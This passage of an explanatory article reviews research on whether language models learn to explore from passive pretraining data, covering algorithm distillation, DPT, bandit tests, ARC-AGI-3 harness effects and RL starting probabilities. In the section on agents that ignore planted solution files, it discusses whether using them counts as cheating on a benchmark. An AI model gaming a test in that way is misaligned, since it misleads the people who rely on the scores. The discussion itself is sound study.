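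L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), for each learning history n and time step t

Here hₜ₋₁ is the earlier part of the history, including rewards, and oₜ is the current observation. This is ordinary log-loss on fixed data, applied to the actions, but the history covers several attempts at the same task. Since the agent in the records keeps improving, the best prediction is usually that its next attempt will be slightly better than its last few. When the transformer acts, the history contains its own attempts instead, and it predicts an improvement on those without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

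One task was a dark room with 9 × 9 squares. The agent knows its own position but has to find an invisible goal within 20 steps, and it starts each episode from the centre. In a harder version with 17 × 17 squares, reaching the goal gives a reward only once, so most of the history contains no reward. Another task requires finding an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer saw fewer than 2,000 of these in training but achieved near-optimal performance on mostly new ones. On the dark-room tasks it matched RL², which trains a network through its own actions to maximise reward over several episodes.

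Laskin and colleagues compared this method with expert distillation, which is the same except that the records come only from agents that have already learned their task. In most of the environments, the expert distillation model failed to explore or improve. When the researchers gave it a history of mediocre play, it stayed at roughly that level, while the model trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

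The history also has to be long enough. In the experiments, near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes because, Laskin and colleagues explain, the model needs information from earlier episodes. Another possible reason is that an agent that found the goal long ago still has it stored in its parameters. If the context leaves out that discovery, the agent is in effect an expert with hidden knowledge, even though it learned everything by trial and error.

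The resulting model can learn faster than the agents it imitates. If the training data keeps only every tenth episode, each episode in the history is ten episodes' worth of progress ahead of the one before, and the model learns to improve in larger steps. The original agents ended up slightly better, but each could do only one task.

The method needs a lot of unusual data. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the dark-room tasks and 4,000 for a water maze with image observations. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024), which tries to reduce this requirement, notes that collecting enough histories can require training thousands of RL agents, and that the ability to learn in context is unstable and can fade as training continues. The transformer also learned passively only by using data from agents that had explored their environments to earn reward.

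### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to teach exploration without showing the model anybody who explores well. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has three parts: a history D of actions and rewards from some task τ, a current state s, and the best action a* in that state. The history can come from someone acting at random. The best action comes from someone who knows the task. Training minimises

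E[ −Σⱼ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ) ]

where Dⱼ is the first j steps of the history, and M_θ gives the model's probability for each action.

From a short history, the model often can't tell which task it is in, so it can't be sure of the best action. It gets the lowest loss by averaging over the tasks that are still possible. For a bandit, this means

M(a | D) = Σ_τ P(a is best | τ) · P(τ | D)

Sampling from these probabilities is Thompson sampling, so the model explores while it is uncertain. Lee and colleagues call it posterior sampling, a more general term that also covers tasks with several states.

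The actions in a history can also be evidence about the task, which causes self-delusion. They carry no such evidence if the player chose each action knowing only the earlier part of the history. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant. If some of the histories came from experts who knew the task, a model trained on them could still treat its own actions as evidence about the task.

DPT pairs an uninformed player's history with an informed expert's answer. Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching does the same, but with a live expert and the model's own actions. With DPT, developers can prepare all the data before training, but they need to know the best action in each training task, and the recorded histories must cover the kinds of history the model will later produce.

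Lee and colleagues trained DPT on bandits with five arms and noisy rewards. Its regret over 500 pulls was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling. They also tested it on a task set in a dark room with 10 × 10 squares. Given histories of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, DPT earned 61.5 on goals it hadn't seen in training. It also explored effectively when it started without a history.

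The model can explore better than the algorithm that generated its data. In one experiment, the arms had features that determined their average rewards, so pulling one arm gave information about the others. The histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored this connection. DPT learned to use the connection and did almost as well as an algorithm with direct access to the features. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT's expected regret over K pulls grows at most like d√K, where d is the number of features, compared with √(|A|K) for an algorithm that treats the |A| arms as unrelated. With 400 arms and two features, DPT's bound is a tenth of the other, ignoring constants and logarithms.

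The proof that DPT matches posterior sampling assumes compliant histories with sufficient coverage and a model that fits its training distribution perfectly. For tasks with several states, it also requires a small change to the training method. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked whether trained models meet two conditions that follow from the theory.

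The first condition is that the model's probabilities depend only on the relevant totals. For arms that either win or lose, a win followed by a loss on the same arm should leave the model with the same probabilities as a loss followed by a win. The second condition is that the model's probabilities shouldn't, on average, rise or fall under its own predictions. If it gives arm 1 a probability of 0.3 now and generates many possible continuations from those predictions, its later probabilities for arm 1 should average 0.3. DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues tested the second condition on two variants that also predict rewards.

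DPT and both variants failed the first test in every setting, and the variants also failed the second. They failed even when their decisions closely followed those of Thompson sampling. A model can therefore explore well without being the ideal reasoner in the proof, but the proof's guarantees don't automatically apply to such a model.

### Scaling up and relaxing the data requirements

The original tasks were small. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a DPT with 928 million parameters on about 710 million steps of data from 209 tasks in ten areas, including robot control, driving and heating systems. Starting with an empty history, the model improved over successive episodes on most of the training tasks. In four areas it was close to the demonstrators' level from the first episode, which suggests it had already learned much of what those tasks required.

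The researchers also kept 46 tasks out of training. Given 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations for each new task, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrators' performance in four areas. It did better than an earlier model trained with algorithm distillation, which had generalised poorly to new tasks. But a model that receives expert demonstrations doesn't have to find out what works, so this result is weak evidence about whether it can explore.

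The histories in *Vintix II* came from expert demonstrators whose actions the researchers had partly replaced with noise, so they cover more situations than perfect play would. But the actions still carry some of the experts' information about the task, so the histories aren't strictly compliant.

Other researchers have tried to train models without examples of the best actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses records of imperfect play. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes one such method, the Decision Importance Transformer, which uses the recorded rewards to estimate how much better or worse each action was than the usual choice, then trains the policy using these estimates. This makes the data easier to collect, but the method no longer weights every recorded action equally, as plain log-loss does.

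Adding RL can help too. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a project that built on algorithm distillation, trained the transformer with an RL objective, and reported a 30% improvement over the original method.

### What kind of records does the web contain?

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) separates the algorithm that produced the history from the one that supplies the action to predict, which is useful for comparing these methods. In ordinary imitation, the two algorithms are the same.

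| Training data | Who produced the history | Action to predict | Does the model learn to explore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | An expert who experiments first | The expert's next action | Yes |
| Algorithm distillation | An agent learning the task | That agent's next action | Yes |
| Expert distillation | An agent that has learned the task | That agent's next action | Mostly not |
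| DPT | Anyone without hidden knowledge | The best action | Yes |

Some web text records people exploring, and some was written by people who already knew the answer. A forum thread about a software bug may record each suggestion, what happened when someone tried it, and what they tried next. Some laboratory notebooks and project logs do the same. Encyclopedias, textbooks and finished programs mostly give the result. Edited text probably gives results more often than it records exploration, but Lampinen and colleagues don't estimate the balance. The total amount of recorded exploration also matters, since even a small share of several trillion tokens could contain a great many experiments.

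Published accounts of an investigation often leave out the failed attempts. To see why this matters, suppose a bug has three equally likely causes, with a test for each. A programmer always tests for cause 1, then 2, then 3, and stops when a test finds the cause. A model trained on the programmer's complete notes learns to do the same. It finds the cause in two tests on average and three at most.

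Now suppose the programmer publishes only the successful test. A model trained on these reports picks one of the three causes at random and expects the test to succeed, but it succeeds only a third of the time. None of the reports include a failed test, so after a failure the model might move on to another cause or repeat the same test. Its lowest possible loss is 1.10 nats per report, the same as for the complete notes, so the missing tests can't be detected from the loss. The programmer's knowledge of the results acts as a confounder because it determined which tests were published.

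Another test with Chinchilla supports the same conclusion. In the main experiment, the expert in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, even after finding the correct feature. Lampinen and colleagues also tried examples in which the expert stopped once a test succeeded. When texture was never the correct feature in these examples, the model did drastically worse on problems where texture was correct. The examples then contained neither two failed experiments in a row nor any test of texture, so the comparison doesn't show which omission made the model do worse.

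### The debate over human records

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects the idea that predicting text gives a model a real goal. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." In his view, a goal has to concern the world outside the model, so that the outcome of an action can show whether it was right. Text shows only what somebody did in a situation. He also argued that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

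The first of these points is close to the argument about log-loss on fixed data, and the experiments above don't contradict it. But a model can learn a strategy without having the goal that produced it. The transformer in algorithm distillation had no reward to maximise, but it still learned to find hidden goals that weren't in its training data.

Sutton's point about prediction is harder to accept as a general claim. Records of experiments include results as well as actions, and a model trained on the full text has to predict both. It can learn something about consequences this way, though confounding limits what it can learn.

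Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue instead from the limits of human knowledge. They expect imitation to reproduce many human abilities competently but not to exceed them in important areas, because new theorems and scientific discoveries are not in the existing data. An agent trained only on the ideas of a thousand years ago might explain physical events in religious terms, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both views by forming hypotheses and testing them. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

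Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million through RL with a proof checker. They also want rewards to come from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a material, because a human rater who judges an idea in advance may reject one that would have worked.

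Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive data need not be observational, in reply to Judea Pearl's related claim that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond association. Text can include the results of experiments, which are still experimental evidence when somebody else reads about them, and it often explains what caused what. A language model may therefore learn from scientific articles and descriptions of debugging how to propose experiments and interpret the results.

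*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* argues more narrowly that scientific writing gives a language model a rough idea of which variables tend to affect which others, because the writers understood the systems they described. Although the model hasn't run any experiments itself, it can use this knowledge to decide which ones to try first.

These arguments are partly about different things, since Silver and Sutton are concerned with facts that nobody has recorded, and Lampinen and colleagues with the strategy for finding them. A model could learn from old records how scientists test a hypothesis, then test a new one the same way. This would meet Silver and Sutton's demand for contact with the world, since they count adapting in context as a form of learning from experience. But it would work only where the recorded strategies are good enough. DPT did improve on the player in its data, but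 its training relied on an expert who knew the best action in every task, and an unsolved scientific problem has no such expert.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, takes a third position. He argues that imitation gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right, and RL can then build on those successes. AlphaProof also fits this claim, since it started from human proofs. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel called imitation a form of RL with episodes one token long. That comparison holds for the gradients but gives no reason to explore, and his claim about first guesses doesn't depend on it.

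In the interview with Patel, Sutton replied that a first guess makes sense only if there is a goal to check it against. By 2026, the disagreement had shifted. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that the trouble with language models is that their parameters stop changing once people start using them. Javed, who founded a company with Sutton to build agents that keep learning, accepted pretraining but did not count adapting to new context as learning.

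Algorithm distillation and DPT are evidence that a model with fixed parameters can learn a new task by trial and error, at least if the task resembles those it was trained on. Sutton and Javed object that the world is too large and varied for any finished training set to prepare an agent for all of it. The drop in performance with 195 training graphs instead of 1,277 is a small example of this problem, but it also suggests that more varied records can prepare a model for a wider range of tasks.

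## How well do current language-model agents explore?

The networks that learned to explore from passive data mostly had training sets built for that purpose. Commercial language models have much broader training, and nobody can tell in advance how well they will explore. Language models explored poorly in early tests. By the end of 2026, the best ones needed fewer moves than most people in games whose rules they had to discover, though other recent agents still left obviously useful information unread.

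### Bandit tests

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play multi-armed bandit games. The main version has five buttons, one that wins 60% of the time and four that each win 40% of the time. Before each choice, the model receives a description of the problem and a record of its earlier choices and payouts. Its parameters stay fixed, so it can learn about the buttons only from this input.

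GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 rounds with the most basic prompt. In over 60% of them, it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this permanent abandonment of the best option a suffix failure. The greedy player on the two-armed machine fails in the same way after one unlucky pull.

Counting suffix failures also takes fewer games than comparing rewards. Every round requires a query to the model, and luck affects the reward in a 100-round game so much that the researchers couldn't run enough games to rank the prompts by reward. Instead, they checked whether the model chose the best arm at all in the second half of a game. A model could pass this test by choosing at random, so they also multiplied the least-used arm's share of pulls by the number of arms. A value near 1 means that the model kept choosing all the arms about equally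 often. Some combinations of model and prompt failed in this way instead.

The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, replaced the list of past rounds with each button's number of presses and average reward, and asked the model to reason before answering. In 40 games of 200 rounds each, it had very few suffix failures and earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same prompt failed when it included the raw list instead of the summary.

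GPT-4 could therefore follow an exploratory strategy if somebody suggested it and kept track of the results. It may have failed otherwise because it didn't try to explore, or because it misread its own results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested the two abilities separately.

In a test of exploitation, models received a finished history with the same number of payouts for each of five arms and had to name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often picked the wrong one, especially when the history was long or the averages were close. GPT-5-mini was right every time. So some of GPT-4's suffix failures were probably mistakes in reading the record, which would also explain why the summary helped so much. Miscounting is enough to explain the pattern, though self-delusion could also produce it.

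Newer models still had trouble when the best action depended on the situation. In one puzzle, the model had to choose an action based on descriptions of items in a room and a history of numerical rewards. Linear regression clearly beat every model tested, including GPT-5.2, even though it picked the best action only about 70% of the time because the true relationship was not linear.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a short list of candidates from a huge set, such as films for a user or titles for a scientific abstract. A standard bandit algorithm then tried the candidates. The models' lists were far better than those from methods without a language model. Suggesting candidates is a useful part of exploration, and knowledge from text plausibly helps with it, but the bandit algorithm still decided when to give up reward for information. Because the study separates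 the two abilities, it doesn't show whether GPT-5 models would abandon the best arm in a full game.

### Solutions that agents leave unread

An agent in a bandit problem knows its options from the start, whereas an agent working on a computer may come across something useful that it wasn't looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do in that situation by placing a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment.

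The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bug reports about software projects, and AppWorld consists of everyday chores in simulated apps for email, notes and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, it was an extra command that, according to its help text, "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and fine-tuned versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, with ten attempts per task.

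| Benchmark | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The definition of "used" is generous, since it includes any command that named the solution, even one that only displayed the file. Opening the file is about the easiest way for an agent to explore, because it takes one command and might complete the task. On AppWorld, the help text appeared in 97.5% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model called the command in only 0.5%.

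On Terminal-Bench, the planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9%. The model used the solution in 37% of runs. If all those runs had succeeded, and their tasks were otherwise of average difficulty, the success rate would have risen by about 21 points instead of 11. In some runs, the model apparently looked at the solution but didn't make full use of it.

Engländer and colleagues found that the choice of tools was one of several things that affected how often agents used what they had discovered. On SWE-Bench Verified, they compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file editor. In every configuration tested, agents with the editor were less likely to use a solution they had come across. Agents restricted to the command line used such solutions roughly twice as often. The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor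 goes straight to editing, whereas one without it has to look around first. But the editor also raised the success rate on the original tasks.

More reasoning helped a lot on two of the benchmarks. At low reasoning effort on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across, compared with 37% at medium effort and 46% at high. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of runs that used the solution rose from 0.8% to 17%. On AppWorld, it stayed close to zero at every effort level.

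Instructions to explore before acting raised success on the original benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points. This is weak evidence because chance can apparently produce a difference of that size on a single benchmark. gpt-oss-120b's score on AppWorld also rose by 2.6 points when the solutions were added, although it used them in only one run out of 200. On Terminal-Bench, agents used the solutions most often when a stricter prompt required them to investigate every file they discovered.

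The researchers fine-tuned one version of Command A Reasoning on successful attempts at AppWorld chores only, and another on successful attempts at a broader range of terminal jobs. Tested on AppWorld with planted solutions, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts, it solved slightly fewer tasks than the broadly trained version (65.8% against 69.0%). Fine-tuning on demonstrations had made it better at one way of doing the chores and reduced the number of ways it tried, as one would expect from a loss that rewards only matching the demonstrations.

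On Terminal-Bench the narrow version also used fewer solutions, but here it was because narrow training had made the agent look around less. It came across the file in 66% of runs, compared with 80% for the broad version. Both versions used about 62 or 63% of the solutions they had seen.

### Were the agents being honest?

Developers try to train models not to cheat, and a file containing the answer to a test could look like something the agent isn't supposed to open. If so, leaving it alone would be good behaviour and would be little evidence about the agent's curiosity. The AppWorld results fit this explanation best, because its help text is the clearest that the command gives away the answer, and agents hardly ever used it.

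Other results are harder to explain as reluctance to cheat. Giving agents a file editor consistently made them less likely to use the solution, though an editor shouldn't affect that reluctance. Fine-tuning on ordinary AppWorld tasks also made them use it less, even though those tasks contain no obvious lesson about cheating. On two benchmarks, more reasoning made models use the shortcut more, when it should have given them more opportunity to notice that the shortcut was improper.

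If a model followed a firm rule against using such solutions, on all tasks or only certain ones, its ten attempts at the same task should mostly agree. The broadly trained Command A used the solution in 6.3% of AppWorld runs, and at least once in ten attempts on 41.5% of tasks. If every run had independently had a 6.3% chance, the second figure would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or 48%. Its use of the solutions was therefore spread across tasks almost at random, so the same model would not use the solution in most attempts at a task but would use it in another.

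Agents may still have a weak tendency to avoid cheating that varies from run to run. Prompting them to investigate every file may have worked partly because it gave them permission. Planting useful information that isn't an answer, such as a note about a broken setting, would better distinguish habit from honesty. For now, habit explains more of the results than honesty does, except on AppWorld, where both are plausible.

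### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a different test, which has no answer key or instructions. The foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning benchmarks and competitions, designed a collection of small video games that resemble neither existing games nor each other. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win.

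Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine mechanics the player has already met. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the grid changes only when the player acts. To make sure players couldn't win by luck alone, the designers ran up to a million random moves in each game and required that these moves beat no level after the tutorial.

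The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent needs on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Thinking doesn't count against the agent, but every action sent to the game does, including a key pressed just to see what it does. The agent therefore has to explore, and to choose experiments that save more actions later than they use.

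The foundation's report that people can solve all of the games doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. It also notes that models are not told how they will be scored.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.51% on the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for official results. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

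OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its second harness, the Provider Adapter. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

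Several other models have since come close to the maximum. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in its results for November, and the foundation announced the competition results on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores with the Standard harness from that announcement:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
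| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models are far behind. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. Inkling 2 Small did much better on the older ARC-AGI-2, where the model has to infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it. It scored 81.7% there, nearly as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 83.9%, but Sonnet scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Two models that are about equally good at finding a rule in given examples can evidently differ enormously when they have to produce the evidence themselves. ARC Prize's list has one score per model and doesn't name the harness, so differences in planning or in the harness could account for part of the gap.

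### Why memory changes the score

Both columns of the table describe the same models with the same parameters. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

OpenAI investigated the difference in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness kept the model's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid of 64 × 64 cells takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model's input could hold at most 42 full grids and would no longer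 include an experiment from 50 moves earlier.

On the machine with one uncertain arm, a player who tested arm B and then forgot what it paid would have borne the cost of the test and gained nothing. On ARC-AGI-3, a player who forgets a result may also have to repeat the experiment, and each repetition counts as another action.

When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, Sol finished all six levels.

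With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because better reasoning led to fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, its scores at medium effort and above were all between 98.4% and 99.9%. Extra thinking on each turn therefore seems to partly replace remembering the thoughts of earlier turns.

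This is consistent with the earlier finding that agents did better when researchers regularly cut back their history. Those agents were mostly older and smaller models, which tended to copy their own past responses, and a history can hurt an agent that imitates it even though it helps one that draws conclusions from it.

The Provider Adapter, which lets models keep their reasoning, is closer to equal conditions for a comparison with people, because human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defends its standard setup on the ground that comparisons are fair only without settings specific to one provider. That is reasonable for ranking models, and the standard setup does test whether a model can tell which of its findings are worth writing down. Claude Fable 5.2 is apparently better at this than GPT-6.2 Astra, though Astra does better when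 both keep their reasoning.

Some harnesses supply part of the strategy as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. The Schema score is slightly inflated because they reran games on which the model scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better score. Even so, most of the ability to play these games was already available in the model in July, and the harness added a procedure for stating hypotheses and checking them.

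*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses a similar method with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model running on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tests its ideas about a game with a short series of actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that remain available when its context runs out. The best version scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Recording rejected ideas helps an agent explore because, if it keeps only its successes, it may test the same wrong idea again.

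ARC-AGI-3 leaves out several difficulties of exploring in the real world. R&D World notes that its games are bounded and deterministic. A key that moves a block once will move it again under the same conditions, so one experiment can settle a question. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit, the best button loses 40% of the time, so the player has to judge how many presses are enough. The games also have a definite end, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth pursuing. R&D World describes a test in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They ran experiments and wrote papers competently, but repeatedly pursued weak hypotheses, and their papers received reject and strong-reject scores.

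### What the scores reveal about pretraining

Neither the early failures nor the rise from 0.5% to 100% shows whether next-token prediction can produce good explorers, because every model tested had further training after pretraining and none of the tests compares a model before and after each stage. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July, ARC Prize attributed its result to stronger logical reasoning, as The Decoder reports. That explanation describes how the model played without identifying which part of its training was responsible.

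*ARC-AGI-3* comes closest to separating the stages. It states that, as of March 2026, base language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest benchmark in the series, and that models made progress once they could reason at length before answering. But on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, "base" covers general-purpose models that answer without extended reasoning, and these may have had plenty of fine-tuning and RL. ARC-AGI-1 also supplies all its examples in advance, so a low score there is not a failure to explore.

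High scores may also come from practice on similar tasks. According to the report, leading models have probably trained on large numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour for each number, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Developers could likewise generate thousands of small games and train on them with RL. A model trained this way would start an unfamiliar game with good guesses about what the keys do, so it would need fewer experiments. The foundation tries to make its games unlike one another, which reduces this advantage but can't rule it out.

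The scores show that a system that began with next-token prediction can explore very efficiently in a new environment, but we can't tell from them how much of the skill came from the pretraining text, from RL or from the harness. A low score is just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly with the official harness but played well once it had better memory and a routine for testing hypotheses, so it would have been a mistake to blame its training for the low score.

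## How does passive pretraining limit what reinforcement learning can find?

Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and RL by measuring how often a base model (one that has had only pretraining) succeeds at a task, then training it with RL and measuring again. RL can easily build on a success that the base model produces once in 30 attempts, but a success that occurs once in a million attempts may never appear during training.

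### How often a success turns up

RL on a language model changes the probability of responses the model has sampled, so it can't directly reinforce a response the model never samples. Pretraining makes this search feasible, because a model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) point out in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* that classical RL agents can often explore by adding random noise to their actions. In a language model, random tokens mostly produce nonsense, while sampling only probable tokens often produces the same idea in different words.

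Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. A group of G independent attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Dilkes and colleagues, like many other researchers, use groups of eight attempts. With a success-or-failure reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. At a success rate of 0.5%, this happens in 96% of groups. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this dependence on finding a success as one of GRPO's two basic limitations. The other is that a single score for the whole attempt doesn't show which steps were good.

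The same problem affects learning to explore. On the machine where arm A always pays 0.6 and arm B pays either 1 or 0, a policy that tests B first with probability p earns J = 6.0 + 1.7p over ten pulls. But RL adjusts the model's parameters, not p itself. In the simplest case there is one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the gradient is

dJ/dθ = 1.7 · p(1 − p)

The gradient is 0.43 when the model's probability of testing B, p, is 50%, but only 0.0085 when p is 0.5%, although testing B is worth just as much in both cases. As p approaches zero, so does the gradient. A model that has learned the always-A records perfectly never tests B, so RL on its own samples would not teach it to.

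If θ follows this gradient smoothly, p grows at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))². Reaching 50% then takes about six times as long from 0.5% as from 3.5%. When p starts at 0.5%, it spends 94% of that time below 10%. Each success makes the next one more likely, so p should stay low for a long time and then rise rapidly.

### Experiments that change the starting probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They trained four Qwen models to produce one exact line from a film, with a reward only if the line appeared. They also fine-tuned a copy of each model to make the line more likely before RL, and another copy to make it less likely. This table gives the chance of producing the line, based on 10,000 samples:

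| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | Boosted copy, before RL | Boosted copy, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 training steps and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues write that Qwen3-1.7B, which started at a probability of about 0.5%, failed entirely, but their measurements show it reached 10%. The copies that had learned to avoid the line all stayed at zero.

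The four models differ in more than their starting probabilities, but the boosted copies show that each could learn the line. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, learned nothing through RL until fine-tuning on the line had raised the line's starting probability.

A more informative reward can make up for a low starting probability. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for how closely its text resembled the line, letter by letter, it reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a problem from AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2% with a reward for the correct answer only, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five steps of the solution. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards and isn't inherent to RL.

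However, to give partial credit, the researchers had to know the solution and list its steps in advance, and a 32-billion-parameter model had to check them. Nobody can list the steps for an unsolved problem. Partial credit also failed in the most extreme cases. Qwen3-8B still never produced the film line, and a copy of the mathematics model that had learned to avoid the correct answer never got it right. That copy's average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the reward for answering 118 instead of the correct 117, so it may have learned to answer 118.

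The starting probability doesn't determine the outcome by itself. With a success-only reward, 3.5% was enough for near-perfect results on the film line, while 3.9% (a rough estimate from 5 successes in 128 samples) led to only 10% on the mathematics problem. There is no reason to expect one threshold to apply to every task.

### The coverage principle

Starting probabilities come from pretraining, which doesn't aim at later search. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why next-token prediction can nevertheless prepare a model for it. Let π_D(y | x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data distribution, and let π̂(y | x) be the model's probability. They define the coverage profile as

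Cov_N = P( π_D(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ), where y comes from π_D

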